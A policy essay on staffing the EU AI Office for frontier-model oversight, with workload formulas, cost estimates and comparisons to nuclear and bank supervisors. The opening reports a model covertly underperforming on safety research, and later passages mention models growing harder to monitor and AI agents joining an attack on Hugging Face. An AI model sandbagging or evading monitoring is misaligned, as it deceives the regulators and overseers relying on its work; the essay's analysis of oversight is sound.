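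A regulator could not be sure that an AI tool would do honest work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes evidence that an OpenAI model silently did worse on safety research than on other work. A regulator that tried out such a model on ordinary legal or coding tasks would see nothing wrong, then get poor results on the files that matter most. Using models from several companies would help, unless they share the fault.

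Planting known breaches in the files is a more direct check. But if a model finds all 20 planted breaches, it could still be missing about one in seven, because a model with that weakness would pass the test about 5% of the time:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A convincing test would need many more planted breaches, all as well hidden as real ones. Writing them takes much the same expertise as finding a real breach.

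## How much capacity frontier AI oversight would need

Supervising the developers of the most capable AI models in the EU would take roughly 90 to 200 people, depending mainly on how many models the regulator tests itself. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40. The two best-known proposals, for 160 and 200 staff, fall within that range, though they are easy to confuse with the Commission's plans for the whole AI Office.

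### The targets proposed so far

The Commission set the first target on May 29, 2024, when it announced that the AI Office as a whole would employ more than 140 people. *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported that the staff would be in place when the Office began work on June 16. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) counted only about 85 that December, and the total did not pass 140 until 2026.

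Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wanted over 200 people by the end of 2025 in the AI Office's units A2 and A3, which handle compliance and safety. He named the units because a target for the whole Office can be met without hiring more supervisors. The Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act in December 2023, but those posts seemed to be spread across the Office, including teams for international coordination and "AI for societal good".

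Voss based his figure of 200 on two comparisons. The Commission had promised 200 staff for the DSA team, and he wanted the same ambition for AI. He also put the UK's institute at more than 150 people, five times the 30 or so then working on the AI Act in Brussels. The British comparison is weaker, since the institute does research and has no law to enforce. Voss argued that supervising the most advanced models would take most of the new staff because it requires knowledge of every systemic risk, the market and the law, but he didn't divide the 200 among these tasks. He was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026, when, according to Uuk, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

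*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts then asked the Commission for 160 in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, a Czech article published by AI Founders in September 2026. The article compares the 160 with the 36 people in the safety unit.

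The recruitment plans that Transformer reported in autumn 2025 would also have brought staff numbers to about 160, but for the entire Office. The think tanks want about four times the current staff in the safety unit, so the matching figures don't mean that the Commission has almost met their request.

| Proposal | Staff | Which part of the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2024 | More than 140 | All of it | June 2024 |
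| Voss, December 2024 | Over 200 | Compliance and safety units | End of 2025 |
| Commission, autumn 2025 | About 160 | All of it | End of 2025 |
| Commission, November 2025 | 53 more | Centralised enforcement and a sandbox | Not given |
| Pour Demain and the open letter, 2026 | 160 (Pour Demain: at least 160) | Supervision of general-purpose models | 2030 |

The 53 posts that MLex reported come with new tasks. Christoph explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, would make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms. Some of the new staff will therefore supervise applications such as chatbots, so the Office could grow by a third without testing any more frontier models.

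Other proposals ask for specific abilities without giving a number. In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society, CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

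### An estimate from the tasks

A staffing target is easier to judge when the work behind it is visible. The tasks for frontier models are fairly well defined. Besides using its powers over developers, the Office must develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office*. A simple formula turns such tasks into staff:

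staff = (yearly person-days of routine work ÷ 200 + investigators) × 1.3

Each person has about 200 working days a year after holidays, illness and training. The factor of 1.3 adds 30% for management, research and defending decisions in court. Every value in the table below is an assumption, but some can be checked against evidence.

| Input | Starting value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable models | 10 | None published |
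| Major releases per developer each year | 4 | Fits OpenAI's record in 2026 |
| Document review per release | 30 person-days | None published |
| Testing per release | 240 person-days | About a sixth of AISI's technical time per model |
| Incident reports | 100 a year, 5 person-days each | None published |
| Inspections | 20 a year, 60 person-days each | The Office has no express right to enter a developer's premises |
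| Investigations | 4 at a time, 8 people each | Two reportedly in preparation; team size is close to the DSA average |

The routine work comes to:

40 × (30 + 240) + 100 × 5 + 20 × 60 = 12,500 person-days

The four investigations need 32 people, so the total is:

(12,500 ÷ 200 + 32) × 1.3 ≈ 123 people

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, so four releases a year is realistic for a busy developer and probably too many for a smaller one. The European Commission could replace this assumption with an actual count. It says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Office held technical compliance talks with them for a year before its enforcement powers began.

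The testing figure matters most, and AISI provides the only real check on it. AISI has about 100 technical staff and tests 13 models a year, which is roughly 1,500 person-days of technical work per model. This greatly overstates the time spent on testing, because many of the staff do research and the team was smaller in its early years. Assuming 240 days of testing per model implies that testing takes about a sixth of that time. If the true share were a third, the overall estimate would rise to almost 190.

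The assumption of eight people per investigation is plausible, perhaps generous. The DSA team had about 138 full-time equivalent staff in 2025 and had opened 14 cases by that November, or about ten people per case, but those staff also did a lot of other work.

Two of the other starting values are too high for the AI Office as it stands. Press reports mention two investigations in preparation, against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models provide for access to documents and models but say nothing about visits. Two investigations and no inspections give:

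(11,300 ÷ 200 + 16) × 1.3 ≈ 94 people

That is the best estimate for the next year or so. The figure should rise after that, because DSA cases have taken around two years and new cases would open before the old ones closed. The Commission opened nine DSA cases in 2024, the first full year of enforcement.

| Change to the starting values | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| None | 123 |
| Two investigations and no inspections | 94 |
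| The Office tests only half the releases | 92 |
| The Office tests no models | 60 |
| Developers release twice as many models | 193 |
| Nine investigations at a time | 175 |
| 1,000 incident reports a year | 152 |

The number of incident reports is the hardest to guess. Most of the tens of thousands that two US senators mentioned in October would never reach a regulator, but if 1,000 did, staff could not spend five days on each without neglecting other work. They would need to sort the reports quickly and investigate only a few.

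AI tools could shorten testing, but models that can work on longer tasks will need longer tests, and it is unclear which effect will be larger. Halving the days spent testing each release would reduce the total as much as testing half as many releases.

### What 40, 160 or 200 people could do

With 40 staff, the AI safety unit could review the documents for 40 releases, handle 100 incident reports, carry out 20 inspections and run two investigations, but it would have no time left to test models. If it dropped the inspections, it could test about five releases a year.

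The real position is somewhat better, because lawyers in the compliance unit can do much of the work on investigations. The estimate of 94 to 123 should therefore be compared with the two units together, as Voss did. The Commission doesn't publish the size of the compliance unit. If it assigned 20 people to frontier models, the combined team would have 60. That would be enough for the starting workload with no testing, or for two investigations and roughly half the testing but no inspections.

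With 160 people, the Office could review and test about 61 releases a year, assuming four investigations and the other starting values. With Voss's 200, it could cover about 84. Either number makes sense if the ten developers release models faster than they do now, or if the regulator wants some spare capacity. But 200 would have been hard to justify on this basis for 2025, when the Office had no enforcement powers.

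The 2030 deadline may reflect how slowly the Office hires. Its total staff rose from about 85 in December 2024 to just over 140 by mid-2026, or about three people a month. At that pace, if every new recruit joined the safety unit, the unit would take a little over three years to grow from 40 people to its target of 160, reaching it in early 2030. Many recruits will go to other units, so the Office has to hire faster even to meet a deadline that is already late for this technology.

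Money is a smaller problem. At the DSA team's average cost of about €153,000 per full-time equivalent, 123 people would cost about €19 million a year, 160 about €24 million and 200 about €31 million. All three are well below the €58.5 million that the Commission plans to spend on supervising large platforms in 2027. But the AI Office has no supervisory fee, so the money has to come from the EU budget. The outcome of the current negotiations over the 2028 to 2034 budget will largely decide whether the Office can have 160 people by 2030.

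### Nuclear plants and banks

Nuclear and bank supervisors also oversee a limited number of powerful, technically complicated organisations, and they have had decades to work out how many staff they need. Their staffing in the mid-2020s gives a rough check on the estimate.

| Supervisor | Staff | Sites or firms supervised | Staff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | 54 power plant sites | About 52 |
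| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | About 700 | 35 licensed sites | About 20 |
| European Central Bank, banking supervision | Well over 1,000 | A little over 110 large banks | About 10 |
| Estimate from tasks | 123 | 10 developers (assumed) | About 12 |
| AI safety unit | About 40 | 10 developers (assumed) | About 4 |

The American figure is too high for this purpose because the nuclear commission also regulates fuel factories, new reactor designs and hospitals that use radioactive material. The European Central Bank's figure is too low because national supervisors supply many of the people who examine each bank. Allowing for both, 12 people per developer looks modest, and four is well below what any of these supervisors has.

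AI oversight may need more staff than this comparison suggests, because a developer may replace its best model within months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades and an inspector's knowledge of it lasts. But nuclear and bank supervisors mostly check analyses that companies have to produce, rather than running tests themselves. If the AI Office relied as heavily on developers' own tests, it would need closer to 60 people than 123. However, frontier model testing lacks the settled methods that nuclear engineering has for such analyses.

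The US nuclear commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Hungary has suggested something similar for AI, with EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Two people at each of ten developers would mean 20 posts, or 26 with the 30% for support. Residents would hear about problems sooner than officials in Brussels, but they might grow too close to the developers. The US commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant for this reason. Most of the leading developers are American, so the plan would also need their consent or Washington's.

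A large staff does not guarantee effective oversight. In 2012, The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the offices of the investment unit whose bets lost the bank over $6 billion that year. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. More examiners might have helped at JPMorgan if managers had sent them to the right unit, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors mainly lacked urgency.

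### What more staff cannot supply

More staff do not help a regulator that is not allowed to see the relevant material. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The break-in happened before those powers began, but the problem could recur whenever a developer decides that an incident in testing is outside the Act and so does not report it.

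Developers also control much of the evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the logs will be less useful to regulators of any size.

Computing power is a separate budget. The example of a 50-task test in an earlier section cost $12,500 to run. Four such tests, one for each risk in the code of practice, on 40 releases would cost $2 million a year:

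40 × 4 × $12,500 = $2 million

That is small compared with the cost of staff. But if longer tasks made each test ten times as expensive, computing would cost about as much as 123 staff. WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* describes a €9 million EU project to strengthen the Office's ability to evaluate models and monitor compliance. That would cover computing for several years at the lower cost, or about six months at the higher one.

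Regulators would need longer to obtain secure facilities than to hire staff. *AI Preparedness*, a list of policy options from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends that Europe build a high-security data centre and warns that the work takes years. The proposal is meant more to support European sovereignty than supervision, but a regulator that tests models for hacking or weapons knowledge also needs a secure place to do it, because without one its new staff can only read what the developer sends.

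CFG also ranks hiring AI experts at close to industry pay among its six most urgent actions, because its other recommendations depend on people in government who understand the technology. The EU cannot realistically match the best offers, but it could afford to match AISI's salaries. The pay gap with AISI at the middle level is about €60,000 to €70,000 a year, so closing it for 60 technical staff would cost roughly €4 million a year, a fifth of the yearly cost of the 123-person team. The EU's single pay scale is therefore a bigger obstacle than the money.

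A supervisor also needs spare staff, because the formula spreads the work evenly over the year and developers don't space their releases evenly. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before release, or about 13 working days. Completing 240 person-days of tests in that time takes 18 or 19 people. If four developers released models in the same fortnight, the Office would need about 74 testers, but the estimate of 123 includes only 48. The Office would have to test less thoroughly or ask developers to wait.

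Emergencies add to this. About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. Spending an hour on the logs of each would take about 88 working days, compared with the five that the estimate allows for an average incident. Keeping a fifth of everyone's time free would raise the estimate from 123 to about 154:

123 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 154

This is close to the think tanks' figure and is probably the best argument for it. However, a finance ministry will see idle staff and may want to cut them after a quiet year. Fire services face the same problem, but governments pay for spare crews because everyone understands what they are for.

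### Small expert team or large one

Some advocates of better AI oversight care more about the quality of staff than the number. Petropoulos and Reddel took this view in 2024, quoting the US Air Force strategist John Boyd, who ranked people above ideas and ideas above machines. The US institute took this approach early, hiring Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, as its head of AI safety within about three months.

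There are good reasons to prefer a small team. The best machine-learning researchers achieve far more than average ones, and they like to work with people as good as themselves. Few EU citizens have the right experience, so an Office that must fill 120 posts quickly will probably lower its standards. A team of 40 can also agree on a test in one meeting.

Even if experts worked twice as fast as ordinary staff at everything, including reading documents and writing legal drafts, the starting workload would need about 61 people, one and a half times as many as the safety unit has. A few brilliant people also cannot cover every specialism. AISI more than tripled its technical staff, even though it could choose which models to test and had no duty to investigate anybody.

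The two sides disagree less than it seems. Petropoulos and Reddel were arguing about whom to hire first and set no upper limit on staff numbers. An AI Office with strong technical leaders could grow without getting worse, because those leaders would choose the recruits and attract some of them. Another 100 people under weak leaders might mostly produce paperwork. The order of hiring matters more than the choice between 120 and 160 staff, and the Office got the order wrong by hiring most of its staff before it had a scientific adviser.

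### Other objections to a larger team

Frontier AI companies have thousands of engineers, far more computing power than any public body and a head start on every model, so many people doubt that regulators can keep up. Bank supervisors are in the same position, since they have never been better at trading than the banks. A supervisor has to know enough to notice a bad answer, but it doesn't have to build the product, and it can make the developer prove its claims. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that even designing good rules takes people who understand how companies train and deploy models.

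Martino Lena points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. A regulator with 200 staff could check every document against the developer's own criteria and still learn little about whether the criteria were any good. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help a small team considerably, because officials could compare ten developers' choices side by side, though they would still need expertise to judge which choices were reckless.

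Another complaint is that national teams duplicate one another's work. In the EU, this applies much less to frontier models than to other AI, because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities check AI systems already on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Centre for European Reform (2024) warned that existing national regulators would find it hard to learn about AI and might make poor decisions. It suggested that countries centralise enforcement, as Spain planned to, or find a quick way to resolve inconsistencies. This is a sensible concern about 27 sets of authorities, but if anything it supports a larger central team.

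The work of the Commission's DSA team and its AI Office overlaps somewhat. ChatGPT now falls under the DSA as a search engine, while the AI Act covers the models behind it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface argues that neither law can replace the other, according to Uuk, and recommends that the two teams link their risk assessments and build a shared risk matrix. This would save staff time at almost no cost.

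British, American and European testers may also each examine the same model. Sharing tests would avoid some of this duplication, but AISI's loss of access in September is a reason not to base Europe's staffing plans on Britain or the United States always sharing.

The last objection is that more officials will mean heavier regulation. In October 2026, 59 European founders, scientists and business leaders published The54's open letter to EU leaders, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*. Its first priority is "Simplification over Suffocation", and they fear that Europe is falling behind in capital, computing and talent. The Centre for European Reform is also concerned that companies are left uncertain about their duties because the Commission can change which models count as a systemic risk.

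Hiring more staff doesn't change what the law requires, and understaffing hurts companies too. Voss complained that businesses waited months for a template for describing training data, and that the Commission began consulting on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans applied. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints, so a company's risk of scrutiny would depend on whether somebody reports it. Most firms would probably prefer a regulator that answers questions quickly and treats competitors alike.

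Still, the objection has some force, because investigators with spare time tend to look for more to investigate, and every request for information costs the recipient money. A large developer can absorb that cost more easily than a European startup. The Commission could limit the risk by tying new posts to the supervision of the most capable models, as Voss wanted, and by publishing how many requests it sends and to whom. It could also let some contracts expire if there were fewer releases than expected.
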